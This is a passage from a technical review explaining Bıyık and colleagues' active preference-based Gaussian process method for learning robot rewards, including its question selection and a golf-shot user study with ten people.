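Much of this difficulty comes from having to infer rewards through a chain of future decisions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, avoid this by showing a person two robot trajectories and asking which is better. They model the reward as a Gaussian process over features of the whole trajectory, such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car. For the person's answers, they use the same Gaussian noise model that Qiao and Beling apply to Q-values, with σ as the noise in the person's judgement. They apply it directly to the rewards of the two trajectories, so the likelihood needs no planning or transition probabilities. Because the method learns rewards for whole trajectories rather than individual states, the usual planning algorithms cannot use them step by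 step.

Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of the reward either. Bıyık and colleagues change the kernel to fix the reward of one reference point at zero, which removes the shared uncertainty that kept the variance of A's reward above 0.5. They then use a Laplace approximation to get a posterior that includes uncertainty about the trajectories the person has already compared, which GPIRL's conditional variance omits.

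The algorithm uses this posterior to choose the next question. It selects a pair of trajectories for which the answer is uncertain under the posterior but the person would find the comparison easy. The answer for two identical trajectories is also uncertain, but only because the person would have to guess, so it provides 0 bits. If two trajectories have equal expected rewards but the difference between their rewards has a variance of 4, and σ = 1, the answer provides about 0.4 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for any single comparison.

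In a study with ten people, a robot arm learned to hit a golf ball towards eight targets that each person had scored privately. The learned reward used only the speed and angle of the shot. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of new answers, compared with 62% for a linear reward with chosen questions and 62% for a Gaussian process with random ones. Each person answered only five test questions, so the difference is six answers out of 50, though Bıyık and colleagues report it as statistically significant. The robot's final shot was also rated highest for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, at 6.9 out of 9, compared with 3.4 for the linear reward and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions. A linear reward always favours an extreme speed or angle, so a robot using one could not aim for targets in the middle.

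The ratings show that both the flexible reward and the choice of questions helped, but the study did not test whether the posterior variances were accurate. The method also works best with a few hand-designed features, because the regression requires much more computation in high dimensions. The 2023 version by Bıyık and colleagues adds a variant that looks only for the best trajectory. This variant came closest to finding that trajectory with very few questions. The original algorithm took much longer to compute and could do better only after many questions.
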